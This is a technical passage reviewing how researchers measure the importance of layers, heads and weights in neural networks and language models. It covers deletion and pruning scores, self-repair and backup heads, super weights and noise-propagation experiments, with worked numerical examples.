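A reset tests a single point, the starting weights. Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019), in *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, tested the whole line between a layer's starting weights and its trained ones. Let θ⁰ be the starting weights of one layer and θᶠ its trained weights. The points on the line are

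θ(α) = (1 − α)θ⁰ + αθᶠ

so α = 1 is the trained layer and α = 0 is a full reset. At each point they also add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, to see how wide the low-error valley is. The layer's *criticality* is the smallest value of

α² × ‖θᶠ − θ⁰‖² / σ²

for which the average training error stays below a chosen limit, with both α and σ between 0 and 1.

Suppose two layers each moved a distance of 10 during training. The first can go 90 per cent of the way back to its starting weights (α = 0.1) while tolerating noise of 0.1, so its criticality is at most 0.01 × 100 / 0.01 = 100. The second can go only 20 per cent of the way back (α = 0.8) and tolerates noise of 0.05, which gives 0.64 × 100 / 0.0025 = 25,600. If we multiply a layer's starting and trained weights by the same factor and compensate in the next layer, the distance and the tolerable noise both scale by that factor, so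 their ratio stays the same. Apart from the cap on σ, the measure therefore avoids the rescaling problem that affects plain curvature.

In ResNet-18, most convolutional layers tolerated a full reset when reset one at a time, but a few did not. Neither the distance a layer's weights had moved nor the singular values of its weight matrix distinguished the two groups. The result for distance agrees with the earlier finding.

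Chatterji and colleagues also added up the criticality of all layers in each of nine networks to predict how well the networks would generalise. On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the sum ordered 28 of the 36 pairs of networks correctly, a rank correlation of 0.55 and the best of the measures they compared. Fourteen of those pairs compared a convolutional network or ResNet with a fully connected network that did far worse. Among the other seven networks alone, the sum ordered 14 of 21 pairs correctly, only moderately better than chance. As with flatness, success at comparing whole networks would not show that the measure ranks layers correctly.

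Which layers are critical can depend on how the network was trained. *What is being transferred in transfer learning* applies a revised version of the measure to networks pre-trained on another task, and reports narrower valleys in the higher layers than in the lower ones.

### Deleting and swapping layers in language models

Large language models are residual networks too, so deleting a layer leaves a usable path through the model. Veit and colleagues showed in 2016 that ResNets, unlike convolutional networks without skip connections, still work after a single layer is deleted. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports the same test on transformers. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other barely raised perplexity.

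Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted each layer of four GPT-2 and four Pythia models in turn, and swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. They ran the altered models on a million tokens and compared the predictions with those of the intact models. The models kept between 72 and 95 per cent of their original accuracy, and those with more layers were more robust.

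The first layer was the main exception. Deleting or moving it made the models spread their predictions thinly over many tokens. Lad and colleagues regard this layer as an extension of the embedding, without which every later layer receives unfamiliar input. Moving the last layer was similarly harmful in Pythia but not in GPT-2. Lad and colleagues could not establish whether this is because GPT-2 was trained with *dropout*, which randomly sets activations to zero and may encourage redundancy, because its layers contain fewer parameters, or for some other reason.

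In the middle of the models, swapping two layers did less damage than deleting one. A simplified calculation explains why. Suppose two consecutive layers add f and g to the residual stream x, and neither addition depends on the other. The table shows the stream after both layers.

| Change | Stream | If f = 3 and g = 3 | If f = 3 and g = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | x + f + g | x + 6 | x |
| Swap the two layers | x + g + f | x + 6 | x |
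| Copy the first layer over the second | x + 2f | x + 6 | x + 6 |
| Delete the second layer | x + f | x + 3 | x + 3 |

Swapping two layers tests only whether their order matters, while copying one over the other tests whether one layer can replace another. If two layers are identical, swapping them has no effect, but the second can still be necessary because the model uses both contributions.

Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, measured how much these differences matter, using the KL divergence from the original predictions. In GPT-2 Medium, 98 of the 276 possible pairs of layers could replace each other with a divergence below 0.1, most of them in the middle, while every pair that included the first or last layer had a divergence above 2. In Qwen3-8B, deleting the layers chosen by the swap test did several times less damage than deleting those chosen by the copy test. In Llama-3.1-8B, the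 two tests worked equally well for choosing layers to delete, even though swapping again disturbed the predictions less than copying. Researchers therefore need to establish which test suits each model.

Lad and colleagues use their results to propose four stages of processing. The first layers combine tokens into words and names, the next build features of the text, later ones turn these features into predictions, and the last ones sharpen the predictions by removing features that are no longer needed. They also draw on other evidence, such as where attention goes and which neurons promote or suppress particular tokens. They describe the boundaries between stages as fuzzy and note that averaging over many tokens can hide effects on particular kinds of token.

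Robustness to deletion is poor evidence that a layer does little. Deleting one layer from their second stage is fairly harmless, yet earlier activation patching experiments found that the same region matters for recalling facts. Several layers may share the work, or later layers may compensate for the missing one (*self-repair*).

Deletion can also overstate what a layer does, because it changes the length of the vector in the residual stream. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Prune & Comp* that every layer of LLaMA-3-8B and LLaMA-2-7B lengthens that vector, one early layer by more than 70 per cent. Later layers normalise their input, so the size of what they add does not depend on the vector's length. If the deleted layer would have lengthened the vector from 10 to 12, and the next layer adds a vector of length 3, that addition is now 30 per cent of the existing length instead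 of 25 per cent, so the next layer has too much influence.

Chen and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the residual stream by a constant that restores its usual length. Removing five of LLaMA-3-8B's 32 layers raised average perplexity on three sets of text from 8.54 to 28.73. When they rescaled after each removal and then reassessed which layer to remove next, it rose only to 14.56. Part of that improvement may come from removing different layers, but they report that rescaling also helps on its own. Some of the damage from deletion is therefore due to a mismatch of scale, which multiplying by a constant can correct.

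### Scoring layers by how little they change their input

Deleting every layer in turn takes many runs of the model. A much cheaper score requires only one pass over some sample text and no deletion at all. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, call it *Block Influence*:

score of a layer = 1 − average cosine similarity between its input and output

The cosine similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 when they point the same way. A layer that barely changes the vector's direction gets a score near 0, and the method deletes the layers with the lowest scores.

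Removing 27 per cent of Llama2-7B in this way preserved 86 per cent of its average score over 13 benchmarks, but the effect varied widely between them. The score fell only from 45.4 to 44.0 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, but from 19.4 to 0.7 on XSum, which requires writing summaries. The model therefore needed at least some of the deleted layers to write summaries, even though it could answer multiple-choice questions almost as well without them.

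Low scores were most common in the middle and later layers, but the last layer was an exception. Deleting it raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. Perplexity rose to only 7.65 when just the layer's attention module was deleted, and to 12.35 when just its MLP was deleted, so almost all of the layer's importance lay in the MLP.

In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), Gromov and colleagues found the run of n consecutive layers whose input and output differed least in angle, deleted the whole run, and then *healed* the model with a little further training. They also tried deleting the deepest layers, except the last one, and then healing the model.

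The score measures how much a layer turns the residual stream, not how much the model depends on that turn. The score also depends on the stream's length. If a layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to a stream of length 2, its score is 1 − 2/√5, or about 0.11. The same addition to a stream of length 10 scores about 0.005. Because the stream usually grows with depth, a later layer can score lower than an earlier one that adds the same vector.

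### A small change with a large effect

Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, prove that a low score does not guarantee that a layer can be safely deleted. For any set of distinct labelled examples and any small positive number ε, there is a transformer that classifies every example correctly but gets every one wrong if its lowest-scoring layer, with a score of exactly ε, is deleted.

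Their simplest construction uses a vector with three entries. The first is evidence for the correct class, the second is evidence for the wrong class, and the third has no effect on the answer. In this example the small signal is 1 and the amplification factor is 100:

| Step | Vector afterwards | Score of the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0, 1, 0) | |
| Layer 1 adds 100 to the third entry | (0, 1, 100) | 0.99 |
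| Layer 2 adds 1 to the first entry | (1, 1, 100) | 0.00005 |
| Layer 3 adds 100 times the first entry to itself and clears the third | (101, 1, 0) | 0.99 |

The correct class wins by 101 to 1. Without layer 2, the first entry is still 0 when it reaches layer 3, and 100 times 0 is 0. The final vector is (0, 1, 0), and the wrong class wins. Layer 2 has by far the lowest score because it adds a tiny amount compared with the 100 in the third entry. Raising the amplification factor brings the score as close to zero as we like.

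The construction needs a later layer that amplifies a small change, and large changes in directions that do not affect the answer, which make the other layers appear more active. Because a proof that such a network exists does not show that training produces one, Hinostroza and colleagues tested three trained models, deleting each of 28 middle layers and measuring accuracy on ten datasets. They left out the first two and last two layers, which are easy to identify as important.

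The correlation between a layer's score and the change in accuracy was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. A negative correlation is expected, because perturbing a layer that turns the residual stream more should reduce accuracy more. Even in Pythia, the score accounts for only about a fifth of the variation.

They also report that the score gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8 per cent of cases. This figure overstates how badly the score performed, because a miss by one place counts as an error and a random ordering of 28 layers would give the wrong rank in 96.4 per cent of cases. Errors they consider substantial occurred in 53.6 per cent of cases.

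The clearest counterexample is layer 16 of OLMo. Its score is low, but deleting it cut accuracy by an average of 66 per cent over the ten datasets, and to chance level on a set of difficult science questions. Hinostroza and colleagues attribute this to the amplification in their proof. The result fits that explanation, but they did not trace the signal through the later layers, so the drop could also come from a mismatch such as the one that rescaling corrects.

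### Measuring the loss of accuracy directly

Their alternative is to delete the layer and measure the loss of accuracy, with an adjustment for guessing:

relevance = 1 − (accuracy without the layer − chance) / (accuracy of the intact model − chance)

On questions with four options, chance is 25 per cent. If the intact model scores 75 per cent and deleting a layer reduces this to 50, the layer's relevance is 1 − (50 − 25)/(75 − 25) = 0.5. If deletion raises the score to 80, the relevance is −0.1. A value of 1 means that the model can only guess without the layer. If accuracy without the layer falls below chance, the formula treats it as equal to chance. The formula is meaningless for a task on which the intact model is at chance.

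The change in accuracy after a layer is deleted measures how necessary that layer is for one task, and the results varied greatly between tasks. Deleting layer 14 of OLMo cut accuracy by about 41 per cent on mathematics problems but by only 1 per cent on programming instructions. Deleting layer 23 of Mistral raised accuracy by about 25 per cent on the mathematics problems and lowered it by 6 per cent on the programming ones. Similarity scores had suggested that the same layers are unimportant whatever the task, because maps of these scores look almost the same for every dataset. Accuracy is noisier than the average angle used in similarity scores, so some variation between datasets is expected, but differences this large are unlikely to be noise.

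The choice of score also affects conclusions about what deep layers do. Gromov and colleagues had found that deleting layers harmed performance on reasoning tasks sooner than on factual questions, which suggested that reasoning needs the full depth of the model. Hinostroza and colleagues repeated the test on LLaMA-3-8B. When they used accuracy to choose which layers to delete, the model still scored above 75 per cent on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, after losing 22 per cent of its layers. But they chose the layers separately for each task, using that task's training data. The result shows that the model can do well on HellaSwag without every layer, but not whether a single shortened model could do well on every task.

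The pruning results depend on the same choice of data. The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks after removing a quarter of LLaMA-3-8B without healing. The intact model scores 70.0.

| Data used to choose the layers | Chosen by accuracy | Chosen by cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Each benchmark's own training set | 67.5 | 59.5 |
| One mixture from all eight training sets | 65.0 | 60.1 |
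| General web text | 50.2 | 59.7 |

Choosing layers by accuracy worked much better with suitable data, but was the worst method in the comparison with general web text. With suitable data, the shortened model scored 84.0 on yes-or-no questions, against 82.0 for the intact model. Choosing by cosine similarity hardly depended on the data, which is useful when it is unclear how people will use the model. Other ways of choosing layers can be unstable too. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) describes work by Kim and colleagues on Llama and Qwen models, where changing the selection objective substantially changed which layers appeared redundant.

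Measuring accuracy also takes a long time because each layer needs a separate pass over the data. Removing a quarter of LLaMA-3-8B took 4.6 hours on average using accuracy, compared with 9 minutes using cosine similarity. Hinostroza and colleagues estimate that removing half of a 70-billion-parameter model using accuracy would take between 1 and 8.5 days on two high-end GPUs.

Another limit is that the score describes only one deletion from an otherwise intact model. Deleting a layer raises the relevance of some layers and lowers that of others. In Mistral on the mathematics problems, deleting layer 23 made layer 31 less relevant, perhaps because layer 31 had been correcting for layer 23. Several layers that had been beneficial to remove no longer were. Accuracy was 22 per cent after deleting the eight layers with the lowest initial scores all at once, and 44 per cent after deleting eight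 layers one at a time and recalculating every score after each deletion. The second procedure can still miss the best set of eight because it never reconsiders a deletion.

Healing, or retraining after layers are removed, narrows the differences between methods of choosing layers. Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of LLaMA-3-8B's layers, then trained each shortened model on the benchmark being tested. Average accuracy was 73.2 per cent with layers chosen by accuracy, 72.6 with cosine similarity and 62.7 with random choice. The gap of about ten points between choosing by accuracy and choosing at random suggests that the choice of layers still matters, although the researchers describe random choice as competitive at this level. With half of the layers removed, the averages were 60.9, 53.6 and 46.9. Cosine similarity may be good enough for an engineer who plans to remove a few layers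 and retrain, even though it is a poor guide to which layers the original trained model was using.

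## Why removing a component can understate or overstate its role

Deleting a component and measuring the damage avoids the errors of derivative-based scores, but the damage can still misrepresent the component's role. It can understate the role when other components partly compensate for the deletion, or overstate it when the deletion also disrupts components that were working normally.

### Backup heads

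The best-known case of compensation is in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The model assigns a higher probability to the indirect object (here "Mary") than to the repeated name in 99.3 per cent of such sentences. They traced this behaviour to 26 heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from it, and three *name movers* attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

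"Interpretability in the Wild" uses mean ablation to remove attention heads, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences that contain three unrelated names. Every sentence in the paper's indirect object identification task repeats one name, so averaging over those sentences would have preserved the information that a name is repeated, which the model uses to find the answer.

Removing the name movers caused several heads that normally contribute little to this task to start copying the correct name. These heads are called *backup name movers*. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well they compensate for the loss. The gap between the logits of the two names was 2.57 in the intact model and 2.29 without the three name movers, so an ablation score would attribute only about a tenth of the gap to the heads that write the answer. Meanwhile, the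 direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the backups at their original outputs, the gap fell by a further 0.57, which confirms that the backups' response had kept the gap from shrinking more.

### The Hydra effect

Each component adds a vector to the residual stream, so we can calculate its *direct effect*, which is how much that vector alone adds to a token's logit. Its *total effect* is the change in the logit when we remove the component and let all later layers recompute their outputs. We might expect the total effect to be larger, since removing a component also removes its input to later layers.

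McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that removing a layer understated its role for most prompts and layers in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They used prompts that ask for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. After they removed an attention layer, a later one often contributed more to the answer, which they called the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the leading token, also lowered it less. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

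Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout causes self-repair. But the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and still shows self-repair, so dropout is not necessary for it, although it may contribute in GPT-2.

An ablation score can be accurate or too low, depending on how other components respond. Suppose that a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron reacts by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's reaction, so the logit falls by 0.3. This is the head's net contribution in the intact model, and its direct effect of 1 overstates its role. Suppose instead that the head adds 1 and a backup adds 0.7 only when the head is missing. The logit again falls by 0.3, but the ablation score now understates what the head normally contributes.

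### How much self-repair there is, and what causes it

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the repair of individual heads on ordinary text, using the definition

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. This compensation is called self-repair. "Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" found it when removing many later-layer heads in several model families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama. Self-repair was usually incomplete, and it varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. On some tokens it exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing the head improved the prediction. Because of this variation, no fixed correction factor can recover a head's direct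 effect from its ablation score.

Some of the repair involves no later head or neuron at all. Just before computing the logits, the model normalises the residual stream by dividing it by a number S, which is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head whose output points the same way as the rest of the stream shortens the stream, so S falls to a smaller value S′, and division by S′ magnifies everything that remains:

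change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose that the correct token has a logit of 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2 per cent change in scale offsets more than half of the head's direct effect.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average. They consider this estimate rough, partly because they had to cap each token's percentage between 0 and 100 to exclude extreme values. The effect also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, zero ablation shortened the residual stream on every token they examined, while resample ablation did so on 91 per cent of tokens. Zeroing another head could raise the correct token's logit even when that head had been raising it. They recommend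 either holding the normalisation fixed or avoiding zero ablation.

Much of the remaining repair came from small sets of neurons that had been counteracting the head and did so less once it was removed. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the last MLP often offset at least 10 per cent of a head's direct effect. The neurons differed between prompts, so there was no fixed set to disable.

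It is unclear why training produces this robustness, since nobody removes heads in normal use. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many layers work by reducing whatever error remains in the current prediction. If an early head fails to copy the name, that error remains for a later head to reduce. Consistent with this, backup heads also copy names on other kinds of text and when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. But induction heads do not seem to have backups, so the explanation cannot cover every kind of head.

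### Whether backups switch on

A deletion compares only two states, so it cannot distinguish a component that switches on after a failure from one that always responds in proportion to the signal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, varied the signal gradually instead. They asked four language models whether statements were true, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried between 53 and 57 per cent of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues set these neurons to

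activation = midpoint of the pair + λ × half the difference within the pair

At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value, at 0 it carries no information about which statement is true, and at −1 it has the value from the opposite statement. They then measured how much each of 81 later components, many of them single neurons, contributed to the correct verdict. For 68 of them, the contribution changed reliably with λ, approximately along a straight line:

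contribution = constant + γλ

γ was negative for 52 components, so their contribution rose as the signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these components *counterweights*. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at intermediate values well. If a component had switched on at some threshold, its contributions would have bent away from the line.

They conclude that self-repair is the release of opposition that was present all along. The evidence against a sudden switch is good for this task, but the broader conclusion is less secure. They chose the 81 components for having weights that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the share of counterweights may be different elsewhere. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads that the method could test fitted the line, all with negative γ. But negative γ does not require opposition in the intact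 model, because a contribution that is already positive can also rise as the signal weakens. In Gong and colleagues' study, the backup heads contributed a total of 0.57 normally and 1.68 without the name movers.

Normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the response examined. This doesn't conflict with Rushing and Nanda's figure of 30 per cent, because replacing one neuron's value with another realistic value doesn't necessarily reduce the norm of the residual stream.

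Their formula also shows that zero ablation can fail to remove a neuron's signal. Suppose that a neuron's activation is 3 for a true statement and 1 for its false counterpart. The midpoint is 2, so setting the neuron to 0 corresponds to λ = −2 for the true statement and λ = 2 for the false one. Zeroing therefore reverses the signal on the true statement, twice as strongly as a swap would, and doubles it on the false one.

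### Removing components together

If one component can replace another, removing both should do more damage than the two separate removals added together. In GPT-2 small, removing the name mover heads and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. The residual blocks that tolerated being reset one at a time but not all at once fit the same pattern.

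Testing every combination is impossible. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 2 × 10⁴³ sets in total. Gong and colleagues avoid this by starting from a known set of important heads, S, and scoring each other head u by

(effect of removing u when S is already missing) − (effect of removing u from the intact model)

Heads that are irrelevant or matter equally in both conditions score near zero, while a backup head scores high. The method needs only two measurements per candidate, plus two shared by all candidates.

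With the three name movers as S, the method ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for single ablation. To test whether similar damage would reveal the same backups, Gong and colleagues removed 16 other sets of three heads that did similar harm at similar depths. The figure fell to 40 per cent, slightly worse than chance. Holding the normalisation fixed raised the original figure from 94 to 98 per cent, so normalisation did not cause the result. The method was less accurate on other tasks, where its scores had an average rank agreement of only 0.12 with the repair each head performed. It also requires someone to identify S first.

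*Shapley values*, from cooperative game theory, need no such starting set. Components are added one at a time to a network that starts with none of them, and a component's Shapley value is the change in performance when it is added, averaged over all possible orders. Ghorbani and Zou applied this method to neurons in 2020. The table compares Shapley values with single and joint removal for two interchangeable components, A and B, in networks whose intact performance is 1.

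| How A and B combine | Loss from removing A | Loss from removing both | Shapley value of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Each supplies half | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both are needed | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| They cancel each other | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Shapley values divide credit fairly between a head and its backup, whereas removing one at a time gives neither any credit. But they don't show whether a component is necessary or sufficient. Given two components, A and B, A gets half the credit if either is sufficient alone, if both are necessary, or if each contributes half of the performance. If A and B cancel, as the two weights in the earlier pruning example did, A gets 0 even though deleting it alone ruins the output.

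An exact calculation requires measuring every combination of components, so in practice researchers average over a sample of orders. For GPT-2 small's heads, 1,000 orders would take about 144,000 measurements, compared with fewer than 300 for the method of Gong and colleagues. On average, half of the heads are missing in the sampled-order measurements, so many of those measurements describe a network operating far outside its normal conditions.

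### Super weights

Deletion can also make a component seem to do more than it does. Yu et al. (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that deleting one parameter out of billions can raise a model's perplexity a thousandfold and reduce its accuracy to the level of guessing. They call such parameters *super weights*.

Deleting a super weight does damage because it removes an unusually large activation. The last matrix in an MLP, the *down-projection*, multiplies the MLP's internal activations by weights and adds the results to the residual stream. When a large weight multiplies a very large activation, the product creates a spike in one entry of the stream, and the skip connections carry it to later layers. Suppose the spike is 200 and the other 2,047 entries have size 1. Deleting the weight reduces the stream vector's length from about 205 to 45, so the next normalisation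 step makes every other entry about 4.5 times larger than usual, and every later layer receives unfamiliar input, whatever the task.

The spikes also depend little on the input. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) ran 1,000 passages through the language model OLMo-1B, and the same nine weights produced the largest spikes every time. A super weight therefore resembles h1 in the first section's small network. That component supplied a constant that later steps relied on, but it carried no information about the input. A super weight's deletion score shows that the model cannot run normally without it, but not that the weight stores the abilities lost when it is deleted.

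A model may keep some abilities even when removing a component ruins its text prediction. When Subramanian and colleagues zeroed two super weights in OLMo-7B, perplexity rose 4,400-fold, from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-option science questions, fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 per cent. In OLMo-1B, zeroing two weights raised perplexity 3,663-fold and cut accuracy from 60.6 to 27.0 per cent, close to guessing. *Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025) similarly reports that a Qwen3 model wrote nonsense without its super weights but still did better than guessing when only the probabilities of the four answer letters were compared.

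Not every model has super weights that these methods can find. Wesel studied *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token to a few of many MLPs, called experts. He looked for weights where both the input and the output of the down-projection spiked. All the models had candidates, but deleting them ruined only Qwen3's text. Some spikes appeared for a single demonstration prompt and vanished when he averaged over 100 varied prompts. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) had identified a few experts whose removal badly damages such models. Wesel found Qwen3's super weights in those same experts.

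### Training only the largest weights

If a few weights matter so much, training only those weights might seem an efficient way to adapt a model. Subramanian and colleagues tested this on ARC-Easy with OLMo-1B:

| What they trained | Number of trained parameters | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60.65 |
| Top-ranked weights | 100 | 25.30 |
| Top-ranked weights | 4,096 | 26.30 |
| Top-ranked weights and their neighbours | 36,864 | 25.59 |
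| Random weights in down-projections | 4,096 | 64.18 |
| Low-rank update to whole down-projections | 1.31 million | 68.77 |

LoRA, a low-rank update, changes every entry of a matrix in a coordinated way through two much smaller matrices. Training only the top-ranked weights reduced the model's performance to chance, while training the same number of random weights improved it. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that being important does not make a parameter suitable for training in isolation.

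The experiment supports a narrower conclusion because it compares large weights with random ones rather than critical weights with unimportant ones. The paper's methods section describes ranking the trained weights by size, but its limitations section identifies them as the super weights that Yu and colleagues had located from activation spikes. Those locations include only two weights for OLMo-1B, too few to account for sets of 100 or more, so nearly all of the trained weights were probably just large. The same paper shows that size is not enough to identify a critical weight, because zeroing the two largest weights had no measurable effect in any of five other models.

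The random-weight result also comes from a single run, and all conditions used the same learning rate. A learning rate that suits ordinary weights may be too high for weights to which the output is very sensitive, so a lower rate might have prevented the collapse. The result is still a good warning against using size alone to choose which weights to train.

### Accuracy that returns without the deleted weights

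Pruning many weights at once can also make them look more important than they are. Many image classifiers use batch normalisation, which rescales activations with a mean and variance stored during training. Pruning removes terms from the sums that produce the activations, so they vary less, but the network still divides by the old, larger standard deviation. Saikumar and Varghese (2025), in *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning*, show that this error compounds across layers. If each of 25 layers retains 90 per cent of the variance it should have, the last layer retains only 0.9²⁵, or about 7 per cent, and its activations are almost the same for every image. When Saikumar and Varghese deleted 90 per cent of the weights in a small ResNet, it put more than 99 per cent of test images into one class.

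To correct this, they recomputed the stored means and variances by running 6,400 training images through each pruned network. They did not restore any deleted weights or change the remaining ones. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet after deleting the smallest 80 per cent of weights.

| Network | Before correction (%) | After correction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 0.1 | 43.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.9 | 68.2 |
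| ResNeXt-101 | under 4.1 | 78.9 |

Most of the apparent damage to the two larger networks therefore came from outdated statistics rather than from the loss of the deleted weights. The deleted weights mattered more in MobileNet, whose accuracy was 72.0 per cent before pruning and was still almost 29 points lower after the correction.

The choice of which weights to delete still matters. Without any correction, deleting weights at random did far more harm than deleting the smallest weights or those chosen by curvature-based scores, though the curvature-based scores improved accuracy by at most about 2 points over deleting the smallest.

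Normalisation can raise or lower an ablation score. Transformers recalculate the scale for each input, which can magnify the signal that remains after a deletion and hide some of the damage. Batch normalisation uses a stored scale, which shrinks the remaining signal and adds to the damage.

### Weights that affect the output and weights that improve it

Even an accurate measure of how much a component changes the output does not show whether it improves the output. Turner, Wu and Batson separate these two properties in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026). A weight's *effectiveness* is the estimated KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without it. Its *helpfulness* is the average increase in loss from removing it, so a negative value means the weight is harmful.

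One study used a one-layer transformer with no normalisation, so neither later layers nor rescaling could compensate for a removed component. Each of the model's *virtual weights* gives the direct influence of one interpretable unit on another, such as an input token on an output logit. The model has about 331 million virtual weights but only 2.9 million parameters. All these connections share a residual stream with 256 dimensions, so the model cannot set each one independently, and some useless connections arise as a side effect of useful ones.

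The size of the largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to any output greatly exaggerates the weight's role. This weight raises the logit of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so any effect it has on the predictions makes them worse. Its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN", because other contributions keep the probability of "utions" low.

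Removing the least effective 70 per cent of virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective were all helpful, but those in the middle of the range were a mix of helpful and harmful. Turner and colleagues explain that there is strong pressure during training to correct a harmful weight with a large effect, and much less to correct one that barely changes the output.

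Only the highest effectiveness scores are therefore good evidence that a weight is helpful. For other weights, researchers have to measure the change in loss directly, which takes a lot of computation because most weights improve some predictions and worsen others. Even for this tiny model, Turner and colleagues averaged the change over a billion tokens and still could not tell whether some of the sampled weights helped or hurt on average.

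## Adding noise to activations and following it through the layers

Researchers can add noise to activations to create disturbances of any size, from almost nothing upwards, whereas deleting a component creates a single large one. They can then track how each later layer changes the disturbance.

### The basic experiment

In a language model, the experiment usually runs as follows:

1. Run the model on a text and save its residual stream at every layer.
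2. Choose a layer, a direction and a length, and add the corresponding vector to the residual stream there, often at the last token only.
3. Let the remaining layers recompute their outputs.
4. Measure the KL divergence between the new and original predictions, or the distance between the new and original residual streams at a late layer.
5. Repeat with other texts, directions and lengths.

When the noise is small, the distance grows in proportion to the noise, while the KL divergence grows with its square. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) gives the median divergence for Gaussian noise at layer 6 of GPT-2 small. The last column shows the values expected from the quadratic rule, extrapolated from the smallest noise level.

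| Standard deviation of the noise | KL divergence | Quadratic prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 0.099 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.536 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.981 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 3.781 | 10 |

The rule is accurate up to a noise level of 0.5. Above that, it first underestimates the change, then greatly overestimates it because there is a limit to how bad the network's predictions can get. A curvature score would therefore be accurate for this layer only at the lowest noise levels.

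### Why early layers look sensitive

Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that a disturbance grows exponentially with the number of remaining layers. A random ReLU network with k neurons per layer and weights of variance s²/k shows why. When a disturbance d enters a layer, the squared change in each neuron's input is (s²/k)‖d‖² on average, which adds up to s²‖d‖² over the layer. About half of the neurons are off and pass nothing on, so each layer multiplies the disturbance's squared length by roughly s²/2. With s² = 2, the disturbance keeps its size. With s² = 4, its squared length doubles at every layer, so after ten layers it is 32 times as long. Raghu and colleagues found that a network starting at s² = 2 showed no exponential growth at first, but training enlarged its weights until it did.

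In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, adding noise of size 0.25 to the weights of the first layer alone cut accuracy by 70 percentage points, while adding the same noise to the fifth layer alone cut it by only 2. This fits the theory, since a change in a layer's weights alters its activations and every later layer then processes the error. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because noise of a fixed size may be larger relative to one layer's weights than to another's.

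An early layer can look important just because of its position. Suppose ten layers are equally important and each amplifies any noise by 30 per cent. Noise added after the first layer grows more than tenfold by the end, while noise added after the ninth grows by only 30 per cent. Ranking the layers by sensitivity would just list them in order of position.

In transformers the growth is usually slower. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, computed how each part of a language model changes a very small disturbance. Attention and MLPs expanded it, while normalisation and skip connections counteracted the expansion. They also cite earlier work in which skip connections turned exponential growth into much slower polynomial growth. A disturbance can also shrink. In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025), pruning a transformer's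 positional-encoding layer changed the next layer's activations less than the pruned layer's own.

### What matching the size of the noise corrects

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple explanation of why the residual stream gets longer with depth. If each of L layers adds an independent vector of length 1, the sum has a length of about √L. Noise of fixed length is therefore larger relative to the stream in an early layer than in a late one. *Norm-matched* noise avoids this because its length is a fixed percentage of the stream's.

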